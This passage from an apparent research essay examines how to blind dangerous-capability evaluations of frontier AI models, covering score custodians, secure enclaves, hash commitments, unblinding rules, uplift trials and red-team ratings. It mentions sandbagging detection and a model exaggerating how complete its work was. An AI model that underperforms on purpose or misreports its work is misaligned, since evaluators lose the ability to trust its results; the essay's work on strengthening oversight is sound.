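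The custodian of the scores could be a separate team inside the developer, an evaluator under contract, a government institute, or an automated system that releases scores only under stated conditions. These options differ in independence, access to the model, clearance to handle secret material, speed, and who can hold them to account.

### A team inside, a contractor or an institute

An internal team already has the model and the tools, and can start the final run as soon as the elicitors freeze the configuration. But it answers to the same executives as the elicitors. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists controls that companies in other industries place on visiting auditors, such as expiring accounts, access only to what a role requires, and logs of every file opened. A developer could apply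 the same controls to its own elicitors. The people administering the accounts would still be employees, though, so outsiders would have little reason to trust the arrangement unless they could check the logs.

A contracted evaluator has no launch date to meet, but it depends on the developer for access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is too short for thorough elicitation, but it could be enough for a custodian, who only has to run a frozen configuration and look for faults.

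Government institutes are better placed to handle secrets. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an organisation divided into need-to-know groups, each with a list of named members. The institute also gives a code name to every major AI company and every pre-deployment test. To seal scores, it would mostly need to add a list of the people allowed to see them. An institute can also draw on national security expertise, so it could hold tests that nobody at the developer has clearance to read.

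That creates a problem at unblinding. AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that bear on national security. An institute might be able to report that a model had crossed a threshold but not which tasks it passed, and the developer would then have to design safeguards without knowing exactly what they needed to prevent. Institutes can also be slow. AISI said its quickest tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its deepest took several weeks. Institutes have no commercial interest in a low score, but an organisation that exists to find danger may be biased towards a high one.

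### Dyno Therapeutics and the capsid test

Dyno, the company that grades some of Anthropic's biology tests, already does part of a custodian's job. One of its tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 concerned adeno-associated viruses, which do not cause disease and are used in gene therapies to carry DNA into cells. Dyno supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, or capsid, each with a short inserted sequence. The model had to estimate the probability that each variant would assemble into a working shell. It submitted its predictions to Dyno's server once and could not revise them.

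Anthropic ran the test in five versions. In the first, the model could use only its own reasoning. In the second, it could also use ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. In the other three, it had to train a protein model using a general protein database, public data on a different type of the virus, or both. The model made eight attempts at each version, with up to 24 hours of tool use, one graphics processor, two million tokens and no internet access.

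The measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen working variant above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Anthropic considered the result notable if the model's average score in the reasoning-only version beat that of a simple application of ESM-2. Mythos 5.1 beat it. It also scored higher than every other model tested, both in that version and in the version with the general protein database.

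The model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in the two versions that included data on the other virus type. Anthropic reviewed both models' work, found the reasoning sound, and decided that the lower score did not indicate a loss of relevant ability. The test is relevant to CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but Anthropic treats it as an early indicator that cannot by itself determine whether a model has crossed that threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 because of weaknesses that human testers had found, such as producing few new ideas.

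Dyno's test hid the answers from the model, but the system card does not show that anyone hid the score from Anthropic's evaluators. It also does not mention a rule against changing the prompt and rerunning the whole test after seeing a result. Anthropic may not have done this, but the design would not have prevented it.

Dyno could close this gap by withholding the scores until Anthropic had frozen its configuration for all five versions and recorded how it would interpret mixed results. This would take little extra work, because the predictions already go to Dyno's server. Scores would be harder to withhold for tests that Anthropic runs and grades on its own machines.

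### When both sides have secrets

An outside custodian has to bring together a model that the developer guards and a test that the evaluator guards. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*ₘ the information it requires from the evaluator, and let *P*ₑ and *R*ₑ be the same for the evaluator. The problem arises when

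*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

Developers and evaluators each need something that the other wants to keep secret. Developers protect the model's weights, its design and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators protect their test questions, which may be dangerous in themselves and which lose their value if they enter training data. Evaluators may also want to conceal their methods, because a developer that knew exactly how they measured a model could improve the result without changing the underlying ability. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that recognised the official emissions test.

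Even if the developer has no particular wish to read the test, it wants assurance that the evaluators are staying within agreed limits and keeping its secrets safe, and the obvious way to get this is to watch what they do. Outside evaluators usually reach the model through the developer's own servers, where the developer could record everything. Some developers offer not to keep data, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify that. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore ran OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions but not on their fully private set.

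Such records create a second danger in a blinded evaluation, because anyone at the developer who could read the model's answers from the final run could mark them and work out the sealed score.

Bucknall and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. An intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography could let one side prove a fact about its secrets without revealing them, though existing work of this kind protected the model and left the test visible to the model's owner. Secure hardware could protect both the model and the test, but an early trial revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

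Bucknall and colleagues also consider the objection that developers should see what outside evaluators are doing because developers know their models best. After reading an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic realised it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would still rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. Another answer is to split the tasks, so that the developer and the evaluators work together openly on a development set and only the held-out set has to stay private.

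How much access outsiders need depends on their role. Charnock and colleagues define three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, earlier snapshots, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, and control over safety filters | General statements, including whether results conflict |
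| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control of how the model chooses its words, and the probabilities behind them | Detailed methods to accompany reported results |
| AL3 | Internal signals and custom forms of fine-tuning | Full reports and transcripts |

They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. They suggest AL3 for models with large jumps in ability when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation, and a close threshold decision fits that description well. Elicitors need at least AL2, since fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompting misses. AL1 is often enough for a custodian, unless the frozen configuration relies on deeper access.

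The information in the last column of the table makes blinding harder. Knowing more about the developer's tests helps outsiders interpret their findings, but it also tells them roughly where the model stands. METR, for example, received scores on 212 benchmarks before it gave its opinion on Mythos 5.1. A developer that wants outside elicitors to be blinded would have to give them deep access to the model but share its own results only with the interpreters.

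### Software as custodian

Secure hardware has advanced since Bucknall and colleagues wrote. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in its memory, so even the company running the machine should be unable to read it. The enclave also produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside it, which lets outsiders check what that software will do with their data before they send any.

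Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. In outline, the procedure works like this:

1. One party starts an enclave, and both check the fingerprint of its software.
2. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, each over an encrypted connection.
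3. Each party reviews the other's code. It may contain hidden passages, provided that these use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
4. The enclave runs the code only if both parties approve.
5. It releases the result to the recipients they chose when they submitted the code.

"Double-blind" here means only that neither party sees the other's secrets, and it doesn't require anyone to wait for the score. In this pilot, staff at AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, decrypted the answers and graded them. The parties could adapt this last step for a blinded evaluation by naming a custodian as the only recipient, or by writing the software so that it releases the score only after the elicitors and interpreters have signed off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special devices that would show each side only the final result.

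The pilot had significant gaps. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI had to accept it without fully inspecting it. An enclave protects its users as long as the company running the computers does not collude with the chip manufacturer, but in the pilot Google ran the computers, owned the model and verified the enclave's fingerprint. The model was also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many machines working together. The encryption adds less than 5% in computing overhead, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

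A score sealed in an enclave could also be lost. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off, and the keys to its data exist only in its memory. A developer that hosted the enclave and expected bad news could destroy the score by shutting it down. To prevent this, the software would need to send an encrypted copy to an outside party before the developer had the chance. The enclave would also need people to help with repairs, because a fixed program cannot reliably distinguish a broken grader from a weak model, or a strange result from a dangerous one.

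| Custodian | Independence | Technical access | Security clearance | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Weak | Full | Company secrets, rarely state secrets | Hours to days | To management, and to outsiders only if they can check the logs |
| Contracted evaluator | Moderate, since it needs the developer's cooperation | Whatever the agreement allows | Varies | Days, after negotiation | Through its contract and reputation |
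| Government institute | Strong commercially, but may lean towards finding danger | Usually by agreement | Strongest | Days to weeks | To government, with secrecy limiting public checks |
| Automated system | Depends on who writes and hosts it | Full, but so far only for small models | Keeps each side's secrets from the other | Quick to run, slow to arrange | Exact records, but people must answer for its design |

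Dividing the job looks more practical than choosing one of the four. An internal team could run the frozen configuration and handle repairs, since it has access and can act quickly. An outside body could choose the held-out tasks, receive the results as they appear and decide when to unblind them. A government institute would suit this outside role best if the tests contain state secrets, and a contracted evaluator could fill it otherwise. Enclaves could later reduce how much the internal team and the outside body have to trust each other.

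### Proving that nobody changed the record

If an internal team handles the scores even briefly, outsiders need proof that it did not alter them, which a cryptographic commitment provides. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes this as a way to commit to a message now and reveal it later. The commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the message, and binding, so that its maker cannot later substitute a different message.

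A common way to make one is to calculate

commitment = *H*(message, *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and *r* is a long random number. Changing a single digit of the message produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages that produce the same string. The custodian publishes the string and keeps the message and *r* secret. At unblinding it reveals both, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check the result against the published string.

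Without the random number, an elicitor could work out the test score from its hash. With 136 held-out tasks, there are only 137 possible scores, from 0 to 136, so the elicitor could hash each one and see which result matched the custodian's. Including a 256-bit random number in the calculation creates far too many combinations to try.

A blinded evaluation would use commitments at three points. Before tuning starts, the custodian commits to the held-out tasks and the decision rule. When the elicitors finish, they commit to the configuration, including the model's weights. After the final run, the custodian commits to the transcripts, the original score and the repaired one. The order matters because a provider that knows the test data before committing to its model can train one that passes the test and fails on fresh data (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory,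 Broken in Practice*).

A commitment shows that a file has not changed, but not that it was accurate. A dishonest custodian could run the test twice, commit to both scores and open only the one it preferred. To prevent this, the outside body should accept one numbered commitment per evaluation and treat any that stays unopened as a breach. Someone also has to check that the developer tested and released the same model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that secure hardware could hash the weights and code during testing and again when the model is in use. It estimated that the technology was one to four years from ready.

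Anthropic has used commitments for a related purpose. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could not give details of software flaws that the model had found but nobody had yet fixed, so they published hashes of documents about those flaws. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Readers can then confirm that Anthropic had the findings when it published the hashes. However, Anthropic controls when the deadline starts, because it runs from Anthropic's report to the maintainers. The deadline for a sealed score should run from an event that the custodian cannot postpone, such as the elicitors freezing the configuration.

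### A rule for opening the scores

Drug trials offer a model for deciding who sees results early. In many trials, the company running the trial sets up a data monitoring committee that works independently of the trial team. The committee periodically reviews unblinded results and advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024). The company's steering committee stays blinded. The trade publication Clinical Leader (2024) reports that, under draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the steering committee should never see outcomes by treatment group and should meet the monitoring committee only in open sessions.

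A speaker at a public meeting of the FDA (2001) said that when a company needs to know whether a trial's chance of success is above 60%, the trial's committee can just tell it "above" or "below" without showing it all the data. This advice also suits sealed scores.

An unblinding rule for a capability test could borrow from both practices. The periods below are illustrative:

1. The custodian opens the scores when it has the elicitors' commitment to the configuration, the complete log of the final run and the reviewers' signed list of repairs.
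2. Until then, it answers elicitors' questions with no more than a yes or no, records each answer and adjusts the final test for what the answers reveal.
3. The interpreters receive the scores first. They apply the recorded decision rule and sign a finding within one working day.
4. The decision-maker then receives the scores and the signed finding together. The elicitors see them the next day, and the outside body checks them against the commitments.
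5. If the conditions in the first step remain unmet ten working days after the elicitors freeze the configuration, the custodian opens whatever scores exist and reports what is missing. The developer may not release the model before the custodian has opened the scores.
6. In an emergency, the custodian tells the safety officer and the security team within an hour, whatever stage the evaluation has reached. If the danger extends beyond the company, it also tells the government.
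7. Anyone who wants more tuning after unblinding has to start a new evaluation with new held-out tasks. The old score stays on the record.

The interpreters see the scores before the decision-maker does, so that nobody can press them for a convenient finding while they are writing it. The elicitors see the scores afterwards because they could otherwise argue about individual failures once they knew how many they needed to overturn. They may still report a real fault, but the signed finding shows what the result was before they did. The deadline prevents a developer from using a model internally for months while its score stays sealed.

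The emergency step needs definite triggers, or the custodian may hesitate. One should be any action the model takes outside the test environment. Another should be a single output that would seriously help an attacker, even if the model fails most other tasks. A third could be a very high score partway through the run.

Suppose a test has 136 tasks, given in random order, and a threshold of 70%. The custodian checks the scores after the first 68 tasks and raises the alarm if the model has passed at least 58 of them, or about 85%. A model whose true pass rate is 90% would set off the alarm about 93% of the time. A model exactly at the threshold would do so less than 1% of the time, and one at 60% almost never. The alarm would miss many models that are only slightly above the threshold, but a decision on those can usually wait a few days for the full result.

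### Keeping safety officers informed

The obvious objection is that the people responsible for safety must never be the last to know a result. If staff are already using a model snapshot whose sealed score is above the threshold, the people who could tighten its safeguards would not know the score.

This objection rules out blinding everyone, but it is much weaker against blinding only the elicitors. In a drug trial, the monitoring committee can see that a treatment is harming patients while the people running the trial cannot. Under the FDA's draft guidance, according to the law firm King & Spalding, committees should weigh safety data against the treatment's benefits. A safety officer at a developer could similarly see every held-out score and transcript as it arrives, including results that make an alarming one look less serious. The emergency step would then require the officer to act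 and bring in others who did not yet know.

An unblinded safety officer could still influence the result, for example by asking for another week of tuning after seeing a low score. The officer should therefore have full power to restrict the model but no power over elicitation beyond what the recorded stopping rule allows. Someone else should supervise the elicitors.

The elicitors could also infer the score from any new restrictions that the officer imposes. The developer could avoid this by treating every new model, from the start of testing until unblinding, as if it had crossed the threshold. A high score would then require no visible change. Staff would have to work under stricter controls during the evaluation, even on models that turn out not to need them. An emergency that called for still stronger measures would break the blinding, and the custodian should then record that the elicitors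 may know the result.

The elicitors could also notice danger, because they read every transcript from the development set. If the custodian has divided the tasks at random, a model that can do something alarming on the held-out tasks will probably do something similar on the development tasks. The elicitors should report anything alarming they see at once, and have to wait only for the score on the held-out tasks.

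## Can blinding reach expert judgement and human trials?

A custodian can seal a score, but several of the most serious threshold decisions depend largely on human judgement. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that "the most significant factor" in judging whether the model could replace these staff was its own extensive daily use of the model before release. The model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

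The decision on novel weapons (CB-2) also depended on weaknesses that human testers had found. Human judgement mattered again for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The system card passages on biology that Mowshowitz quotes describe another exercise in which experts graded people's work with the model. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one AI research task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", though he thinks the decisions are mostly good.

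### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model. It is the most direct test of a threshold such as CB-1, which is about how much a model helps people who have basic training. The participants cannot be blind, because they know whether they have the model. A placebo would have to be a chatbot that seems helpful but isn't, and nobody can make one. Researchers could give the comparison group an older model behind the same interface, but the trial would then measure only the new model's advantage over the old one.

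Participants in a trial may persist for longer if they know they have a powerful assistant, or give up if they know they don't. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and list such expectancy effects among nine challenges. They say older kinds of trial face these effects too, but the standard remedies are inadequate in studies of language models.

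Graders can be kept blind by labelling each submission with only a participant number. The median study in the interviews had 110 participants, or 55 in each of two equal groups. Suppose the groups do equally well, and 15 submissions in each are borderline. Graders who know which group each submission came from, and expect the model to be useful, might pass 10 of the 15 from the model group and 5 of the 15 from the other. The trial would then show a false uplift of 5/55, or about 9 percentage points. If around 30% of participants pass, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/55), or about 8.7 points, so the graders' bias is about as large as the typical error from chance. Recruiting more people would reduce the chance error but not the bias. Graders who hoped to find no uplift could hide a real effect of the same size.

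Removing names may not be enough if the submissions are written plans, since text from a chatbot often has a recognisable style. Researchers could ask everyone to fill in the same short form. An editor could rewrite the plans, which would hide the style better, but the editor might also correct mistakes.

Laboratory results don't have this problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a copy of its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned the novices to use either language models or only the internet. A grader can check whether a participant's cells have grown without knowing anything about the participant.

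The researchers registered the trial before the participants started, and registered the statistical analysis plan after the start but while the group labels were still hidden. If graders have any discretion, a trial needs blinded grading as well as an analysis plan fixed before unblinding.

Other trials leave graders little discretion. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people without a science background and 47 with one. Five of its eight sets of tasks were multiple-choice and marked against an answer key, so blinding their graders would have added almost nothing. But choosing the right answer on a screen is further from making a weapon than growing cells in a laboratory is. Developers who favour trials that are easy to grade objectively could therefore learn less about whether a model crosses the threshold.

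Sealing the results interferes less with an uplift trial than with an automated test. The participants elicit the model's capabilities themselves as they work, so the research team doesn't need to see which group is ahead. The team only has to keep the model and the instructions unchanged, and someone outside it can watch for danger.

Paskov and colleagues describe how a developer may update a model or its safety filters in the middle of a study, so that participants in the same group receive different treatments. They propose that developers provide fixed, versioned snapshots. People in the comparison group may also use AI anyway, since it is now part of many everyday tools. If a model raises the pass rate by 20 points, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly use it with the same benefit, the trial will show a gain of only 15 points, and blinded graders would not notice the error.

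Small trials can also miss real uplift, however carefully the graders are blinded. With 55 people in each group and a 30% pass rate without the model, the true uplift has to be about 26 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A trial of this size that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence that a model is below a threshold.

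Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Public preregistration would at least show outsiders that a trial had taken place. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the interviews reveal little about how developers run their own trials.

### The tabletop exercise

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a company called Frontier Design Group also ran a tabletop exercise, in which people plan a project on paper. It paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered version of *Magnaporthe oryzae*, a fungus that attacks rice. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The aim was to find out whether a generalist with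 a model could match a specialist, which is close to the criterion for CB-2, although the task was defensive.

The same independent experts graded the plans of all five teams. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell specialist work from generalist work. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded, and Anthropic agreed, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The specialists still did slightly better because they noticed small technical problems, including a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

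Anthropic does not state whether the graders were blinded. The graders had probably not been told which teams had specialists, since Anthropic reports that they could not tell. All the teams had the model, so there was no comparison group to conceal.

With only five teams, the exercise could not have shown a specialist advantage at the usual 5% level from rankings alone. There are ten ways to choose two teams from five, so the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. The graders' failure to see a difference therefore does not show that there was none.

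Seven of nine participants also said the task would have been impossible without the model. They knew they had it, and none of them had tried the task without it. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare-earth metals. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants can be right that a model made the work possible even if the work is not very good, but their answers are weak evidence of whether it would succeed.

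The graders of that later exercise estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Blinding could improve this comparison, because a grader who knows that a report comes from the newer model may expect it to represent more work. Anthropic could give two groups of teams the same task with different models, mix up the reports, and ask graders how long each would take a person working without AI. The graders would not need to know which models the teams had used, or even that models were being compared.

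### Red-team ratings

In red teaming, people try to get a model to do harm so that the developer can see how far they get. Anthropic's experts developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1, and the same experts then rated the scenarios. One scale, from 0 to 4, measures uplift. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 4 means that it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Another scale, from 0 to 3, measures how feasible the plan is. The biology experts gave the model a median of 2 for uplift, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

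The expert therefore both elicits the model's performance and scores it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made overoptimistic plans but readily revised them when challenged, and that people who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. So a low rating could mean either that the model is weak or that the expert did not challenge it enough. Experts who have spent days on a scenario may also find it hard to judge the result objectively, and some may be reluctant to say that a model is as good as the leaders of their field.

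A developer could separate the two jobs like this:

1. Each expert works with the new model and its predecessor under code names, in random order, on scenarios of similar difficulty.
2. The expert records a rating for each model and seals it.
3. The custodian removes the code names and any remarks about which model seems newer, then mixes the plans with others that experts made without a model.
4. At least two other experts rate each plan, then read the transcript and note where better questions might have produced more.

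Feasibility is easy to rate this way, because everything the rater needs is in the plan. Uplift is harder to rate, because only the first expert knows how much of the plan was already familiar and how much time the model saved. The second rater can see in the transcript who suggested what, but may credit the model with an idea the expert already had. It would make sense to keep both uplift ratings and look closely at where they differ.

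Giving models code names could make comparisons between them fairer. The biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model equal to or below the older one. If they knew which was which, their expectations could have biased the comparison in either direction. Experts may recognise a model from its style, but even imperfect blinding would make it harder to rate a model on its reputation.

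The bigger obstacle is the shortage of experts. If two models are equally good and nobody gives a tie, three experts will all prefer the newer one by chance one time in eight, and five experts will do so one time in 32. Only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, and one disagreed sharply with the others. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the decision depends too heavily on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts. Using separate raters would require more experts, each of whom would have to read plans for mass harm.

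The same post calls for more automated tests that target the real obstacles to making such weapons. These tests would give a custodian more to seal, but they also involve choices about elicitation. On Anthropic's RNA design test, for example, the post estimates that human participants received two to ten times the resources the model did, so the model's score may understate its ability.

### Daily use

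Nobody can hide a model's identity from the people who work with it every day, or stop them from forming an opinion of it. Those who work for the developer often know when the company hopes to release the model, and they may have helped to build it. Their experience is still valuable because they see the model deal with unclear instructions, large codebases and projects that last for weeks, which few tests reproduce.

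Their estimates may be less reliable than their observations. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and on average they reported being about four times as productive with it as with no AI. The company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The two figures measure different things, since a faster programmer may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, but METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains.

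Written cases are easier to blind than impressions. Anthropic already collects examples from internal use in which the model did worse than a skilled researcher would. In the examples for Mythos 5.1, the model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was or ignored key instructions. Because the collection contains only failures, evaluators cannot use it to tell how often the model does as well as a person.

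In a blinded version, the custodian would draw tasks at random from the company's logs, including those that went well. Someone would prepare a short file on each task containing the request, the work and the result, but no names. The custodian would add similar files on work by earlier models and human researchers, and raters from another team would judge whether each piece met the standard expected of a skilled researcher. If they accepted 80 of 100 human files and 60 of 100 from the new model, the gap would be 20 points, with a standard error of about 6.3 points.

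The comparison is fair only if the people and the model had similar tasks. Staff tend to give a model the work they think it can do and keep the rest, which would make it look better than it is. To avoid this, the company could randomly assign some incoming tasks to staff or the model. Even then, a short file cannot show whether a model would choose the right problem to work on for the next six months. METR suspects that this kind of judgement matters more in real AI research than in most tests, and it found that Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level at it.

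Anthropic has built a test called CoBench from part of its daily work. The model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood before engineers solved a problem, and has to find the cause. Another model grades its answer against the real cause. A custodian could seal these scores like any others.

The results for Mythos 5.1 show how staff impressions can affect how a score is interpreted. The model scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, although Anthropic's staff had found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artefact of the test, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tended to investigate more briefly. That may well be right, and it did not affect the decision, because Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%. But if the score had been close to 85%,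 a similar explanation could have decided the outcome. Anthropic could reduce this risk by asking staff to write down their impressions before anyone unseals the score.

### Does the discretion just move elsewhere?

If a developer blinds its automated tests but bases its decision on expert opinion and daily use, people who want a particular outcome can still influence the final judgement. The blinding might even do harm by making the whole decision look more rigorous than it is.

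This objection is strongest where a test can rule a capability out but cannot establish it, as in Anthropic's two tests with Dyno Therapeutics. A low score on such a test would be good evidence that a model is below the threshold, and blinding would help to show that nobody had produced that score by giving up early. Mythos 5.1, however, reached at least one of the marks that Anthropic had set for each test. Because high scores leave the question open, the decision then depended on human judgement, and sealing the scores would have had little effect on that judgement.

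A developer could limit its discretion with a rule that judgement may add caution but never remove it. If a sealed score passed the cutoff, the company would have to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, whatever its staff thought. This works only if passing the test implies that the model has the dangerous ability. Models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's older AI research tasks, yet the company does not believe they can replace its researchers. Applied to those tasks, the rule would have counted the threshold as crossed too early.

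Another approach allows judgement but has the interpreters record it before unblinding. They read the expert ratings and case files, then write down how likely they think it is that the model has crossed the threshold and how strongly a high score should change their minds. Suppose they start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and agree that a score above the mark is five times as likely from a model that has crossed the threshold as from one that has not. If the score is above the mark, the odds become 5 to 4, or about 56%. The interpreters may still conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, but they have to explain which of their earlier figures was wrong. Those figures are also judgements, but the interpreters make them before they know which ones will produce a convenient answer.

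Blinding does not help if the threshold itself changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers updates to its thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the novel-weapons threshold used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now applies to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. The same expert ratings could lead to different findings under the two wordings. The change does not show that anyone wanted a particular result, and there can be good reasons to make a definition more precise. A developer can address the problem by settling the wording before testing begins and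 applying any change only to later models.

People can also disagree about the final judgement when they have a numerical estimate. For the AI research threshold, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, noting that a few days earlier METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Hiding that estimate from the people who produced the underlying data might have made it more trustworthy, but someone would still have had to decide whether such an uncertain estimate was close enough to 2.

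A third party could test how much such a decision depends on who makes it. *Review of the CB risk determination* proposes giving a third party all the unpublished evidence behind a decision and letting it publish its own conclusion. The developer could withhold its own finding until the third party had signed one. If the two agreed, the developer's preferences would be a less likely explanation for the result. If they disagreed, a rule recorded in advance could require the developer to keep the stronger safeguards until both had identified the evidence they read differently.

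## What do developers and testing institutes do now?

METR, a third party, already reviews some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence, but in a different order from the one just described. Its review of a risk report starts from Anthropic's own conclusion, and Anthropic may redact what METR then publishes.

Published procedures also cover the early steps of a blinded evaluation better than the late ones. METR and the International Network both separate tuning tasks from the tasks used for the final score, but neither asks evaluators to hide the final score from the people who did the tuning.

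| | Separate tuning and final tasks | Configuration frozen before the final run | Scores hidden from elicitors | Outside scoring | Decision rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological tests of Mythos 5.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Dyno for two tests, independent experts for the tabletop exercise | Numerical marks for the automated tests, but no rule for combining them |
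| METR, 2024 guidelines and later time-horizon tests | Yes | METR chooses the scaffold first, but may repair faults afterwards | No, since evaluators compare the development and test scores | A third party can check the failed runs | Suggested rule: 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold |
| International Network, 2026 guidance | Yes, in three sets | Yes, tuning ends before the final run | Final tasks stay out of sight during tuning, with no rule about scores | Written for outside evaluators | Recommends preregistration, but does not cover interpretation |

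"Not stated" means only that the document does not cover the point. Anthropic may well tune on separate tasks without having written it down.

Individual practices at other organisations do not show whether elicitors there see the scores that decide whether a threshold is crossed. These practices include AISI's elicitation protocol, CAISI's list of known cheating risks and the outside grading of Google's model in the secure-enclave pilot. The information that OpenAI gave METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max does not show this either.

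Neither Anthropic's account of its chemical and biological tests nor the International Network's guidance gives an example of elicitors tuning a model while someone withheld from them the scores that bear on a threshold. This is limited evidence, since one document covers a single model and the other gives general advice. The sandbagging study comes closer because one team worked blinded, but it was a research exercise and no release depended on the result.

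### How Anthropic reaches a finding

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training. It bases its final determination on the version it intends to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. The evidence comes from automated tests, uplift trials, red teaming by outside experts and third-party assessments. Anthropic publishes a system card for each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. The latest risk report came out in August 2026 and describes the position on 15 July.

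Tracking scores across a model's snapshots can alert evaluators to a possible faulty run or sandbagging if the final version scores far below the earlier ones. But the earlier scores also give whoever judges the final version a good idea of what it will score. An elicitor who worked on the earlier snapshots will have a good idea too, unless a custodian sealed those scores as well.

Readers of Anthropic's system card can't always tell which snapshot produced a score. In its summary of findings on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot, but two pages later it explains that several CB-1 scores came from an earlier helpful-only version. The later passage is more specific and presumably correct. A log that tied each score to a frozen configuration would have removed the doubt.

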